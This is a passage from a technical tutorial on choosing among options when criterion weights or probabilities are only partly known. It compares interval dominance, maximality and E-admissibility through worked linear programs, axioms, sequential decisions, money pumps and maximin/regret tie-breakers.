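1. Minimise V_x(w) over W for every option x, and let L be the largest of these minima.
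2. Maximise V_x(w) over W for every option except the one that attained L.
3. Reject the options whose maximum is below L.

It is enough to compare each option's maximum with L, because if y dominates x, then x's maximum is below y's minimum, which is at most L. In the example, L is 2.35, the minimum of E.

For maximality:

1. Take a pair of options x and y, and minimise V_x(w) − V_y(w) over W. If the minimum is positive, reject y.
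2. Otherwise, maximise the same difference. If the maximum is negative, reject x.
3. Repeat for every pair.

For E-admissibility:

1. Take an option x and write down the constraints that define W.
2. Add the constraint V_x(w) − V_y(w) ≥ 0 for every rival y.
3. Check whether any w satisfies all the constraints together. If none does, reject x.
4. Repeat for every option.

The analyst can also replace the 0 in step 2 with a margin t and make t as large as possible. The option is E-admissible if the largest t is not negative, and otherwise t shows how far it falls short. For option E, the program is to maximise t subject to

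- 2.35 − 4w ≥ t (against A)
- 4w − 1.65 ≥ t (against B)
- 0.35 − w ≥ t (against C)
- 2.5w − 0.65 ≥ t (against D)
- 2.65 − 4.4w ≥ t (against F)
- 0.28 ≤ w ≤ 0.70.

The solution is t = −0.05 at w = 0.4, where the constraints against B and C both bind. For C, the same program gives t = 0.2375 at w = 0.5875, so C is E-admissible with some margin.

| Rule | Programs for n options | For 6 options | For 1,000 options |
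|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 2n − 1 | 11 | 1,999 |
| Maximality | at most n² − n | 30 | 999,000 |
| E-admissibility | n | 6 | 1,000 |

E-admissibility, the strictest rule, needs the fewest programs, although each has n − 1 extra constraints. Kikuti and colleagues report that many had expected it to be the hardest to compute, because it does not reduce to pairwise comparisons. Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli had already found the main idea for computing it, but they had not discussed how much computation it takes. The idea reappeared in 2005 in two independent papers, one by Kikuti's group and the other by Utkin and Augustin, *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*. Utkin and Augustin's version maximises the sum of the probabilities, with a cap of 1, and accepts the option if the sum reaches 1.

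With three or more criteria, the answer is harder to see without a solver. Kikuti and colleagues give an example with five options. If we translate it into weights, the first criterion's weight is between 0.10 and 0.35, the second's is between 0.20 and 0.40, the third's is between 0.35 and 0.65, and the three weights add up to one.

| Option | First score | Second score | Third score | Lowest value | Highest value |
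|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3.30 | 5.60 |
| a₂ | 0 | 5 | 8 | 4.30 | 6.45 |
| a₃ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| a₄ | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.20 | 4.70 |
| a₅ | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4.15 | 5.10 |

Interval dominance rejects only a₄, whose highest value is below a₃'s lowest value of 5.00. Maximality also rejects a₅, because the program that minimises a₂'s advantage over a₅ gives 0.05, at the weights (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), so a₂ is better at all permitted weights. E-admissibility keeps a₁, a₂ and a₃, because each is best at some permitted weights. At (0.30, 0.25, 0.45), for instance, a₃ is worth 5.00, against 4.90 for a₁ and 4.85 for a₂. Maximality keeps the same three options, and the two rules often agree in this way.

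Evaluating every option at the corners of W is enough to determine interval dominance and maximality without a solver, because a linear function on W takes its largest and smallest values at corners. The corners are just the endpoints 0.28 and 0.70 when there are two criteria, but their number can grow very quickly with many criteria, so this method may not help there. Finding the best option at each corner is not enough to determine E-admissibility. B is best at 0.28 and A at 0.70, but C is best over most of the interval, and an analyst who looked only at the endpoints would lose it. C is a counterexample to Utkin and Augustin's suggestion, made in a footnote, that one can recover the weights that make an option best from the corners at which it is best.

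If W is not convex, as with the statement that either the first or the second criterion is the most important, the analyst can split it into convex pieces and solve the programs on each. Maximality then rejects x only if the same rival beats it in every piece, while E-admissibility keeps x if it is best at some point in at least one piece. Constraints that multiply unknowns are harder to handle, and they can arise when the unknowns are probabilities of independent events. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021), which speeds up the programs for interval dominance, does not cover such cases because they need nonlinear methods.

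### Interval dominance as a first pass

Since interval dominance never rejects a maximal or E-admissible option, Troffaes suggests running it first and then applying the rule that takes more computation to the remaining options. This gives the same result as applying that rule to all the options. For maximality, if a discarded option y beats x at every weight, then the option that beat y also beats x. For E-admissibility, a discarded option is not best at any weight, so removing it cannot make another option E-admissible.

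How many programs this saves depends on how many options the first pass rejects. If it leaves 100 of 1,000 options, the two stages together take at most 1,999 + 9,900 = 11,899 programs, against 999,000 for maximality alone. If it leaves 900, they may take 811,099. For the six options, the first pass saves nothing. Maximality alone takes 29 programs, because one program is enough to settle A against F. The first pass takes 11 and removes only D, and maximality then takes another 19, making 30.

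Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, compared three algorithms for maximality on random problems, controlling what share of the options was maximal and what share survived interval dominance. Applying interval dominance first helped one of the older algorithms but not the other. It also did not help their own algorithm, which was the fastest in every scenario when run without this step. Part of their improvement came from starting each program at a point already known to satisfy the constraints and stopping early. The solver can stop once it has shown whether the minimum is above or below zero, because maximality depends only on the sign of the minimum.

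### When there are too many options to list

These counts assume that all the options can be listed. Routes, schedules and rankings are combinations of smaller choices, and their number grows too fast to list them all. In *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities*, Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen (2022) study software that ranks a set of labels, such as the possible topics of a text, from most to least relevant. There are m! ways to rank m labels, so ten labels have 3,628,800 rankings. Comparing all pairs of rankings would require solving about 13 trillion optimization problems. Testing E-admissibility would require solving 3.6 million, each with 3.6 million extra constraints.

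Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen say E-admissibility is harder to compute than maximality, although the counts for short lists suggest the opposite. This seems to be because maximality only compares pairs of rankings, and those pairs have a structure that an algorithm can use. They measure a ranking's error by the number of times it puts an irrelevant label above a relevant one. The difference in expected error between two rankings then depends only on the pairs of labels they order differently. In an example with four labels, one ranking puts the second label last and the other puts it first, but both order the remaining three the same way. The same calculation settles the comparison for all six possible orders of those three labels. They use this result to propose approximate algorithms, but leave experiments to later work.

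It is still easy to find some E-admissible options in such problems. Anyone who can solve the ordinary problem at a single weight gets one each time, and for a single probability distribution the best ranking simply sorts the labels by their probability of being relevant. What is hard is knowing when the list is complete. With two criteria, a method called dichotomic search answers this, and the six options show how:

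1. Find the best option at each endpoint. This gives B at 0.28 and A at 0.70.
2. Find the weight at which these two are equally good, which is 0.5, and solve the problem there. C is best, with 2.50 against 2.00 for A and B.
3. Repeat for each neighbouring pair. B and C tie at 0.4, and C and A tie at 2/3. No other option does better at either weight, so the search stops.

Five ordinary optimisations find A, B and C. The search can stop there because every option's value is a straight line in w, so an option that beat B anywhere between 0.28 and 0.4 would also beat it at one of those two weights. Choosing which weights to try is much harder with more criteria. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) extends the method to any number of criteria. The search may miss an option that only ever ties for best, so an analyst who wants these too must check the weights where the ties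 occur.

### When the scores are uncertain too

So far the scores have been exact. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) covers this case for a finite list of options and any linear constraints on the weights. But the analyst may know a bus's safety score only to within a range. *Extended methods for identifying dominance and potential optimality in multi-criteria analysis* covers problems where both the weights and the values on each criterion are imprecise. The weighted sum then multiplies one unknown by another, so the programs are no longer linear.

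The programs are linear again if each score has its own range and the ranges are independent. Because weights are never negative, an option is worth most when all its scores are at the top of their ranges, whatever the weights. To check whether y always beats x, the analyst gives y its lowest scores and x its highest. To check whether x could be best, she gives x its highest scores and every rival its lowest.

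Suppose every score in the six-option example could be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction. The difference between two options' scores could then be wrong by up to 0.10.

- A's smallest advantage over F was 0.02, so F is now maximal.
- E's smallest advantage over D was 0.05, so D is maximal as well. It also survives interval dominance, since its value can reach 2.35 and E now guarantees only 2.30.
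- E fell 0.05 short of being best and F fell 0.02 short, so both are now E-admissible.
- D fell 0.40 short, so E-admissibility still rejects it.

A small error in the scores thus brings back almost all the options that the range for w had ruled out. Interval dominance and maximality keep all six, and E-admissibility keeps five.

These results depend on the errors being independent. If one badly calibrated instrument shifts every option's score on a criterion by the same amount, the differences between options do not change, so maximality and E-admissibility reject the same options as before. Interval dominance stops rejecting D even in this case, because it uses an interval computed separately for each option.

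Sometimes the person can compare differences in scores, for instance by saying that C improves on E in safety by more than E improves on D. The analyst then cannot move each score to the end of its range independently, but she can treat each product of a weight and a score as a single new unknown. If a score lies between l and u, its product with the weight w lies between l·w and u·w, and both bounds are linear in w. This works as long as each statement about scores concerns only one criterion, so that the same weight multiplies all of its terms.

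### Ties

Whether an option survives can depend on how the rule treats exact ties. Suppose that w lies between 1/3 and 2/3, inclusive. At w = 2/3, A and C are both worth 2.667, and at every smaller weight C is better. Maximality as defined above keeps A, because C is not strictly better at every weight. A weaker condition for rejection, which requires a rival to be at least as good at every weight and better at some weight, removes A.

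Either convention is defensible, but mixing them can break the rule that every E-admissible option is maximal. A ties for best at w = 2/3, so it is E-admissible under the usual definition, but it is not maximal if the analyst uses the weaker condition for maximality. The analyst also needs to decide whether an option that ties for the highest score counts as best. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* describes an E-admissible option as equal to the maximiser, as if there were only one. Taken literally, this would reject two options with identical scores even if they were better than everything else.

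Weights of zero cause another kind of tie. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, gives an example of five investments with payoffs in three economic scenarios. One pays 37, 25 and 23, and another pays 35, 20 and 23, so the first Pareto-dominates the second. But if the investor cannot rule out that the third scenario is certain, both are worth 23 under one compatible distribution, and strict maximality keeps the second. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (2024) distinguishes efficient solutions, which nothing Pareto-dominates, from weakly efficient ones, for which no alternative improves every criterion at once. The second investment is only weakly efficient. Removing Pareto-dominated options first solves the problem, as does requiring every weight to be at least some small positive number.

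### From a single weight to no information

Narrowing the compatible set W can remove options but never restore them. Under maximality, a rival that is better throughout W is also better throughout any part of W. Under E-admissibility, an option that is best nowhere in W is best nowhere in any part of it. Under interval dominance, an option is rejected when its maximum value is below a rival's minimum, and narrowing W can only lower that maximum and raise that minimum.

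| Compatible set | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | C | C | C |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | C | C | C |
| 0.28 to 0.70 | A, B, C, E, F | A, B, C, E | A, B, C |
| 0 to 1 | all six | all six | A, B, C, F |

With a single weight, every option's interval shrinks to a point, and all three rules choose the option with the highest value, or several options if they tie. The second row shows that a range of weights can also be enough to single out one option. For weights between 0.45 and 0.60, C is worth at least 2.45 and every other option is worth at most 2.40, so even interval dominance leaves only C.

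With no preference information, W contains every weight from 0 to 1. A rival then beats x at every weight exactly when it is better on every criterion, because W includes the weights that put everything on one criterion. Maximality therefore returns the weakly efficient options, which are the Pareto set plus any dominated options that tie each dominating rival on at least one criterion. Interval dominance may return more, since it rejects x only if some rival's lowest score is above x's highest.

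E-admissibility can return fewer options. Jansen and colleagues state that without information every option is E-admissible unless another beats it in every state. That is true if the decision maker may also choose by lottery among the options, but it fails for a plain list. Nothing Pareto-dominates D or E, yet neither is best at any weight. *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) explains that a weighted mixture of other options can dominate an option that no single one of them dominates. The earlier mixture of 20% B and 80% C dominates E, and equal parts of B and C give (1.5, 3), which dominates D's (0.5, 3). Optimisation researchers call options like D and E unsupported, and *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* notes that they may make up most of the efficient solutions when the options are combinations of whole-number choices. In such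 problems, E-admissibility can discard most of the Pareto set before anyone has stated a preference.

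## Which rule to use: what each one guarantees and where it fails

For weights between 0.28 and 0.70, interval dominance keeps A, B, C, E and F. Maximality drops F, and E-admissibility drops both E and F. It is more informative to compare the rules by checking whether each one's selections are consistent across different menus of options. A single menu cannot show which rule is better, because each rule applies its own test. Economists describe a rule's selections with a choice function c, which maps any finite menu M to c(M), the set of options the rule keeps.

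### Conditions on how choices respond to the menu

Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, single out three conditions from the economics literature:

- Chernoff: an option that survives from a menu also survives from any smaller menu that contains it. If N ⊆ M, then c(M) ∩ N ⊆ c(N).
- Expansion: an option that survives from each of two menus also survives when the menus are combined. In symbols, c(M) ∩ c(N) ⊆ c(M ∪ N).
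- Aizerman: removing rejected options does not bring another rejected option back. If c(M) ⊆ N ⊆ M, then c(N) ⊆ c(M).

Maximality satisfies Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman. Shrinking a menu cannot create a rival that beats x at every weight, so Chernoff holds. If no such rival exists in M or in N, none exists in M ∪ N, so Expansion holds. For Aizerman, suppose y beats x at every weight. If the rule also rejects y, then some option beats y, and that option beats x too. In a finite menu, repeating this step leads to an option that beats x and that the rule keeps. Removing rejected options leaves that option in the menu, so x is still rejected. Interval dominance satisfies all three conditions for the same reasons, because it also rejects options by a transitive pairwise comparison.

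E-admissibility satisfies Chernoff because an option that is best at some weight is still best there after other options are removed. It satisfies Aizerman because removing only rejected options leaves every option that was best at some weight. But it violates Expansion, because E is chosen when paired with A, B or C alone and rejected when all four are available. E is at least as good as each of the others at some compatible weight, but B and C together are enough to exclude it, since E is at least as good as B only when w ≥ 0.4125 and at least as good as C only when w ≤ 0.35.

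The Chernoff and Aizerman conditions together imply that c(M ∪ N) = c(c(M) ∪ c(N)), which economists call path independence. An analyst with a long list can therefore split it into batches, apply any of the three rules to each batch, and apply the same rule again to the combined survivors. She will get the same result as if she had applied the rule to the whole list at once.

All three rules violate a fourth condition, which Bradley calls all-or-nothing in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*. It requires that if adding options to a menu removes one of the survivors, all of them are removed. Under maximality and E-admissibility, B and F both survive when they are the only options. Adding A removes F, which A beats at every weight, but B stays. Bradley does not count this as a flaw, because the condition makes sense only when the survivors are equally good by a single standard. He compares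 set-valued rules to a vegetarian who crosses every meat dish off a menu, since the dishes that remain need not be equally good.

### Which utilities could produce the choices

An observer who sees only which options survive from each menu may ask whether a list of utility functions could explain the pattern. Benavoli and Azzimonti report two answers that the economist Hervé Moulin gave in 1985 for finite sets of options from which at least one always survives.

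- If the choice function satisfies Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman, there is a finite list of utilities such that x survives exactly when no rival is better under every utility on the list. The converse also holds.
- If it satisfies Chernoff and Aizerman, there is a finite list of utilities such that x survives exactly when it is best under at least one of them. Again the converse holds.

In the example, maximality has the first form. Two utilities are enough, the weighted sums at w = 0.28 and w = 0.70, because an option that beats another at both ends also beats it at every weight between them. E-admissibility has the second form. The ranking of the six options changes at twelve points between 0.28 and 0.70, so thirteen utilities, one for each ranking, reproduce E-admissibility's choices from every menu of these options.

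Maximality cannot represent someone who keeps E against B and against C but rejects it when both are available, however many utilities the observer tries. E-admissibility allows this behaviour, and Benavoli and Azzimonti describe the rule as requiring less consistency. Even so, for the same compatible set, E-admissibility never keeps an option that maximality rejects.

### Axioms that separate the two rules

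Moulin's utilities can have any shape. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, found axioms that lead specifically to expected values under a set of probabilities, which correspond to weighted sums under a set of weights. He starts from what it means to reject an option. A person who rejects x is convinced that some other option y on the menu is better, but she need not know which one. "Better" here means that she would still want to swap x for y if she had to pay some small positive price. De Bock calls a choice function Archimedean if it satisfies three requirements based on this interpretation:

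- Adding the same scores to every option does not change which ones survive (translation invariance).
- Judgements about improvements are coherent. Making no change is not an improvement, a gain of at least some fixed amount on every criterion is one, and adding or scaling up improvements gives another improvement.
- A continuity condition captures the idea that an improvement is still one after a small enough price.

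The continuity condition is complicated because menus are finite, and De Bock concedes that it may be the least intuitive part. It is weak enough to cover someone who believes only that a coin is unfair, whose set of probabilities for heads contains every value except 1/2. A stronger version of the condition would not allow that set.

Adding one more axiom gives each rule. Mixing requires that if some combination of the available changes, each multiplied by a positive factor, is an improvement, then at least one of the changes is an improvement by itself. Binarity requires that a rule keep an option from a menu exactly when it keeps that option in a pairwise choice against each of the others. De Bock proved that an Archimedean choice function satisfies mixing if and only if it is E-admissibility for some set of probabilities, and binarity if and only if it is maximality for some set of probabilities.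 If it satisfies both, it maximises expected value under a single probability distribution.

B, C and E show why the axioms conflict. Swapping E for B changes the scores by (−2.35, 1.65), and swapping E for C changes them by (0.65, −0.35). Neither change is an improvement at every weight, but one fifth of the first plus four fifths of the second is (0.05, 0.05), a gain on both criteria. Mixing therefore requires rejecting E from a menu of B, C and E. Binarity requires keeping E, because E is not rejected when compared with B alone or with C alone. *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) faces a similar conflict and drops a convexity axiom from an earlier system because that axiom is hard to reconcile with maximality.

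Interval dominance is not even Archimedean, because it violates translation invariance. It rejects D because of E. Adding one unit to the second score of both options changes D to (0.5, 4), worth between 1.55 and 3.02, and E to (2.35, 3.35), worth between 2.65 and 3.07. These intervals overlap, so D survives, although the difference between the two options has not changed.

| Condition | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
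|---|---|---|---|
| Chernoff | yes | yes | yes |
| Expansion | yes | yes | no |
| Aizerman | yes | yes | yes |
| All-or-nothing | no | no | no |
| Translation invariance | no | yes | yes |
| Binarity | yes | yes | no |
| Mixing | no | no | yes |

### The dispute over option E

Troffaes's argument against keeping E is that a lottery with a 20% chance of B and an 80% chance of C has expected scores of (2.4, 2.4), which beat E's on both criteria. Any chance of B between about 12% and 23% makes the lottery worth more than E at every compatible weight. No lottery can beat an E-admissible option in this way, because the option is best at some compatible weight. At that weight, every option in the lottery is worth at most as much, and so is their average.

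How strong this argument is depends on whether the decision maker can use an average of B and C. A council buying a hundred buses can order twenty of B and eighty of C, and its fleet will average 2.4 on both criteria. A council that needs one bus can only draw lots between B and C, and it will get a bus that scores either (0, 4) or (3, 2). If it cares about how that bus performs and not just about the expected scores, it may prefer E.

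Bradley, writing in 2015 about sets of probabilities, defends maximality. He asks why the existence of lotteries should matter to someone choosing from a menu without them. His main complaint about E-admissibility is that it violates Expansion. If you would choose steak over fish and steak over chicken, he argues, you should be able to choose steak when all three are on the menu. He gives a formal example with three bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first wins 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails, the second does the reverse, and the third pays nothing either way. E-admissibility permits the third bet when it is paired with either of the others, but not when all three are available. Bradley grants that maximality permits too much, and he treats being maximal as necessary but not sufficient for a rational choice.

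Whether Expansion is a reasonable requirement seems to depend on why the weight is unknown. If the person has a true weight that nobody has found yet, at least one of B and C is better than E, though nobody can say which. E-admissibility rules out E for this reason, but maximality still allows it. If instead her criteria conflict and she has no true weight, there is no fact about which option is best. She can only compare E with B and E with C separately, and neither comparison counts against E.

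Even if she has a true weight, she may have a reason to choose an option that is certainly not the best. E guarantees 2.35, more than any other option, so a cautious person who cannot draw lots might want it, but E-admissibility removes it before she can consider how safe it is. E-admissibility therefore seems better when the aim is to find the best option under an unknown true weight, or when the options can be divided or drawn by lot. Maximality seems better when values conflict, or when the person wants to choose cautiously among the remaining options.

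### When lotteries make the rules agree

If the menu includes every lottery over its options, the two rules usually agree. Peter Walley proved that they do whenever the compatible set is convex and closed, meaning that it contains its boundary. In the example, both rules then keep A, B, C and every lottery between B and C or between C and A. The lotteries between B and C are best at w = 0.4, where B and C tie, and those between C and A are best at w = 2/3. Both rules reject the lotteries between A and B. An even lottery, for instance, is worth 2.00 at every weight, while C is always worth at least 2.28. Adding lotteries to the menu removes E from the maximal set but adds infinitely many lotteries to it.

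The rules can still give different results if the compatible set is not convex. Suppose a committee has two members, one with w = 0.28 and one with w = 0.70, and the menu is A, B and C.

| Option | Value to the first member | Value to the second member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| B | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| C | 2.28 | 2.70 |

Neither member ranks C first, so E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality keeps it, even when lotteries are allowed, because no lottery between A and B beats C for both members. The first member prefers the lottery to C only if A's chance is below about 34%, and the second only if it is above about 94%. C looks like the obvious compromise, so its rejection counts against using E-admissibility for groups whose members hold only a few distinct views. An analyst can avoid the problem by including all the weights between 0.28 and 0.70, but then the compatible set contains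 weights that no member holds.

The rules can also disagree when the set is convex but does not contain its whole boundary. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2003 paper that has Levi among its authors, first extended Walley's result to open sets, which contain none of their boundary, provided that the menu consists of finitely many options and the lotteries over them. They then gave an example with a set that is neither open nor closed. Translated into weights on three criteria, the compatible weights satisfy w₁ ≤ 1/3 and w₂ ≤ 2w₁, but w₂ = 2w₁ is possible only when w₁ is above 0.2. The three options are:

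| Option | Scores | Value |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| f₂ | (1, 0, 0) | w₁ |
| g | (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2) | 0.2 − 2w₁ + w₂ |

Because w₂ is never above 2w₁, g is worth at most 0.2. It reaches 0.2 only when w₂ = 2w₁, but there w₁ is above 0.2, so f₂ is better. g is therefore never best, and E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality keeps g, even when lotteries are allowed, because no option or lottery beats it at every compatible weight. f₁ ties with g on the permitted part of the boundary w₂ = 2w₁. Any lottery that includes f₂ is worth less than g at some weights close to the missing part, where g is worth almost 0.2 and f₂ is worth less.

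Adding the point (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to the set makes g E-admissible, because all three options are worth 0.2 there. Maximality gives the same answers with or without this point. Schervish and colleagues conclude that E-admissibility can distinguish between sets that no pairwise comparison can tell apart. This helps when inferring a set of weights or probabilities from choices. It matters less when choosing among a few options, because analysts normally include the boundary, and Walley's result then applies.

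### Choices in sequence

Many decisions are made in stages, and the number of complete plans grows quickly with the number of stages. Ten successive choices between two actions give 1,024 plans. Dynamic programming, also called backward induction, avoids listing them all. It starts with the last decisions, discards the actions that the rule rejects there, and builds longer plans only from the remaining actions. This is valid only if no discarded action belongs to a plan that the rule would keep when comparing all complete plans.

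Maximality and E-admissibility meet this requirement. If E beats D at every weight, then any first step followed by E beats the same step followed by D. And if D is not the best ending at any weight, then no plan that ends with D is best at any weight.

Interval dominance does not meet this condition, because it violates translation invariance. Suppose the first stage adds one unit to the second score, and the second stage is a choice between D and E. At the second stage, interval dominance rejects D, so backward induction discards the plan that ends in D. But the complete plans ending in D and E have scores (0.5, 4) and (2.35, 3.35), and their intervals overlap, so interval dominance keeps both when it compares whole plans.

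De Cooman and Troffaes (2005), in *Dynamic Programming for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain*, showed that dynamic programming works for maximality and for a criterion they call robust optimality. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) extends the analysis to decision trees, which also contain chance events. Backward induction works there for maximality and E-admissibility but not for interval dominance. Backward induction with interval dominance can still serve as a first pass, since it keeps all the maximal plans, and possibly others.

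*Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) gives algorithms for all three rules, which Kikuti and colleagues later developed further. The algorithms keep a list of surviving partial plans at each decision point. When a chance event leads to several later decisions, they combine the lists from those decisions and apply the rule to the resulting combinations. Three decisions with two surviving partial plans each, for example, give eight combinations. Backward induction therefore saves less work with a set-valued rule than with a rule that leaves one action at each point.

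When probabilities are unknown, a plan's expected value includes products of several unknowns along each path, so the programs are no longer linear. Kikuti and colleagues make them linear again when the bounds for each chance event do not depend on those for the others. They replace a bound such as α ≤ P(X given Y) ≤ β with αP(Y) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ βP(Y), which is linear in the joint probabilities. If only the weights are unknown, the programs stay linear because each plan's expected scores are known.

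### The money-pump objection

Backward induction with maximality or E-admissibility never discards a plan it should keep. But a person who applies either rule to each choice separately can end up with a plan that the rule rejects. Suppose she owns A, and someone offers her B in exchange. B is better than A at weights below 0.5, so both rules allow her to accept. She can then exchange B for F, which both rules also allow because F is better than B at weights above 0.512. If she makes both exchanges, she ends up with F, which is worse than A at every compatible weight.

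A sequence of trades that leaves someone certainly worse off is called a money pump, and the losses can continue after one round. Suppose each swap also lowers her score on both criteria by 0.1. She could keep swapping between A and B without limit, because A is better by more than 0.1 at one end of the weight range and B is better by more than 0.1 at the other, so the loss never makes the next swap worse at every weight. The objection is that rational preferences should not permit this, so they must be complete.

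The rules permit these trades but do not require them. A person with partial preferences may refuse any swap, whereas someone with circular preferences, who prefers B to A, F to B and A to F, would have a reason to make every one. Schervish and colleagues proved that under either maximality or E-admissibility, no finite combination of bets loses money in every state if each bet is the only admissible choice when the alternative is not to bet. The money pump is consistent with this result because refusing is also admissible at each step.

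A rule that considers only the options now available must give up partial preferences to prevent the pump. It has to satisfy a condition that Benavoli and Azzimonti call negative transitivity: whenever A beats F, every third option B must lose to A or beat F. Otherwise the person could trade A for B and then B for F. For a finite set of options and a preference that never ranks two options each above the other, negative transitivity holds exactly when a single utility function represents the preference. To keep partial preferences and avoid the pump, a rule must therefore let the choice depend on something besides the present menu, such as a plan or a memory of past offers.

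#### Choosing whole plans

If the person knows in advance which offers are coming, she can compare complete plans at the start. The possible plans end with A, B or F, and both rules reject the plan that ends with F. She can keep A, or take B and then refuse F. Kikuti and colleagues call a decision maker resolute if she commits to a complete plan at the start, and consequentialist if at each point she considers only what is still ahead.

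They prefer the consequentialist approach because a resolute person has to examine every plan at the outset, which is rarely feasible, and her later choices no longer reveal what she would prefer at that point. They illustrate the difference with someone whose preferences violate independence. At the outset, she values one plan at 1,125, a safe alternative at 1,000 and a third plan at 924. When she reaches the second decision, the action that her favourite plan prescribes is worth 2,494 to her and the other action 3,000. If she is resolute, she still takes the action worth 2,494. If she is a consequentialist, she foresees that she would switch, so she chooses the safe alternative at the outset. If she doesn't plan ahead, she starts on her favourite plan, switches, and ends up with the third plan, which she originally ranked last.

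Being resolute requires less of a person under maximality and E-admissibility, because every step of a surviving plan would also survive if the rule compared only the options still ahead. She has to refuse some options that the rule permits, such as F, but never has to take one that it rejects. Backward induction also finds the surviving plans without listing every plan. Unexpected offers are a more serious problem. If she swapped A for B without knowing that F would become available, she has no plan that requires her to refuse F.

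#### Remembering what was turned down

Another policy works without foresight. The person never takes an option that is worse, at every compatible weight, than one she has already turned down. After giving up A, she must refuse F. As long as she can keep what she has, this policy always leaves her an acceptable choice. If she has followed it so far, her present option is not worse than anything she has turned down, so she can keep it unless a new offer beats it at every compatible weight. Such an offer is not worse than anything she has turned down either, so she can accept it.

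Under E-admissibility, the policy requires her to check whether a new option would be permissible on a menu of everything offered so far. Suppose she swaps C for B and then B for E. The rule permits both swaps, and neither C nor B beats E at every weight, but the rule rejects E when B and C are both on the menu. Under maximality, she only needs to compare the new option with the past options one at a time, because maximality satisfies binarity.

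The drawback is that her choices now depend on her history. Two people with the same values and information who face the same choice between B and F may have to choose differently because one of them once turned down A. Consequentialists object that options no longer available should not affect the decision. An observer who sees her refuse to exchange B for F might also conclude that she prefers B, when she has no preference between them.

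The policy also needs an exception for bad luck. If she gives up A for B and then loses B in an accident, every option left may be worse than A. Applied literally, the policy would forbid them all, including F, even if F is the best of them.

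## Getting from several surviving options to one action

For weights between 0.28 and 0.70, E-admissibility leaves A, B and C, and maximality also leaves E. A council that needs one bus can apply a second rule to select one, answer another question about its preferences, or simply pick one of the remaining options. A program that chooses on someone's behalf can also return the choice to that person.

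Picking freely is easy to defend if the criteria conflict and the decision maker has no further preferences to express. It is riskier if she has a true weight that nobody has found. Picking A would give her 1.76 less than B if that weight is 0.28, and picking B would give her 1.60 less than A if it is 0.70.

### Maximin, maximax and minimax regret

Three well-known rules pick a single option, apart from ties, without assuming anything about which compatible weights are likely:

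- Maximin chooses the option whose lowest value over the compatible set W is highest.
- Maximax chooses the option whose highest value over W is highest.
- Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret over W is smallest. The regret of x at weight w is the best value available at w minus V_x(w).

With a weighted sum, an option's regret is always largest at a corner of W, so only the two endpoints need checking here. B is best at 0.28, with a score of 2.88, and A is best at 0.70, with a score of 2.80.

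| Option | Lowest value | Highest value | Regret at 0.28 | Regret at 0.70 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| B | 1.20 | **2.88** | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| C | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| D | 1.25 | 2.30 | 0.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| E | **2.35** | 2.35 | 0.53 | 0.45 | **0.53** |
| F | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 0.02 | 1.95 |

Maximin picks E and maximax picks B. Minimax regret also picks E, just ahead of C.

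Troffaes proves that a maximax choice is always E-admissible, because no rival can be worth more at the weight where that choice reaches its highest value. A maximin choice is always maximal, because a rival that was better at every weight would also have a higher minimum. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, prove that a minimax-regret choice is maximal too. A maximin or minimax-regret choice need not be E-admissible, as E shows.

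Salo and Hämäläinen list several other rules. One takes the option with the highest midpoint of its value range, which is C with 2.49. Another takes the option most likely to be best, given a probability distribution over the weights. If all compatible weights are equally likely, that is also C, which is best over 63% of the range, compared with 29% for B and 8% for A. A third takes the option with the highest value at central weights, which lie near the middle of the compatible set. In simulations, rules based on central values lost the least value on average. But Salo and Hämäläinen suspect this is partly because the simulated intervals extended above and below the true weights by the same ratio.

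Because the rules select different options, a group member who wants B can argue for maximax, and one who wants E can argue for maximin. Salo and Hämäläinen therefore recommend agreeing in advance on the principles for applying a rule.

### Does E deserve to win?

E is never the best option, so choosing it always means giving up at least 0.05, but never more than 0.53. Choosing C means giving up nothing when w is between 0.4 and 2/3, but 0.60 at w = 0.28. C is better than E at every weight above 0.35, which is five sixths of the range.

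The result depends on which set the second rule is applied to. Levi's approach applies it only to the E-admissible options. Here those are A, B and C, and both maximin and minimax regret pick C. Applying the same two rules to the maximal options gives E.

Salo and Hämäläinen criticise choosing the option most likely to be best, because it excludes options that do reasonably well throughout the set without ever being best. They call this a rather optimistic stance when information is incomplete. The same criticism applies to E-admissibility, but it seems less serious if the decision maker can still learn more about her preferences. If she could find her exact weight, she would end up with A, B or C, so excluding E early matters little while there are still useful questions to ask. It matters more if she has to decide now, unless she can draw lots. A 20% chance of B and an 80% chance of C has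 an expected regret of at most 0.48, which is less than E's 0.53.

### How the choices respond to new information

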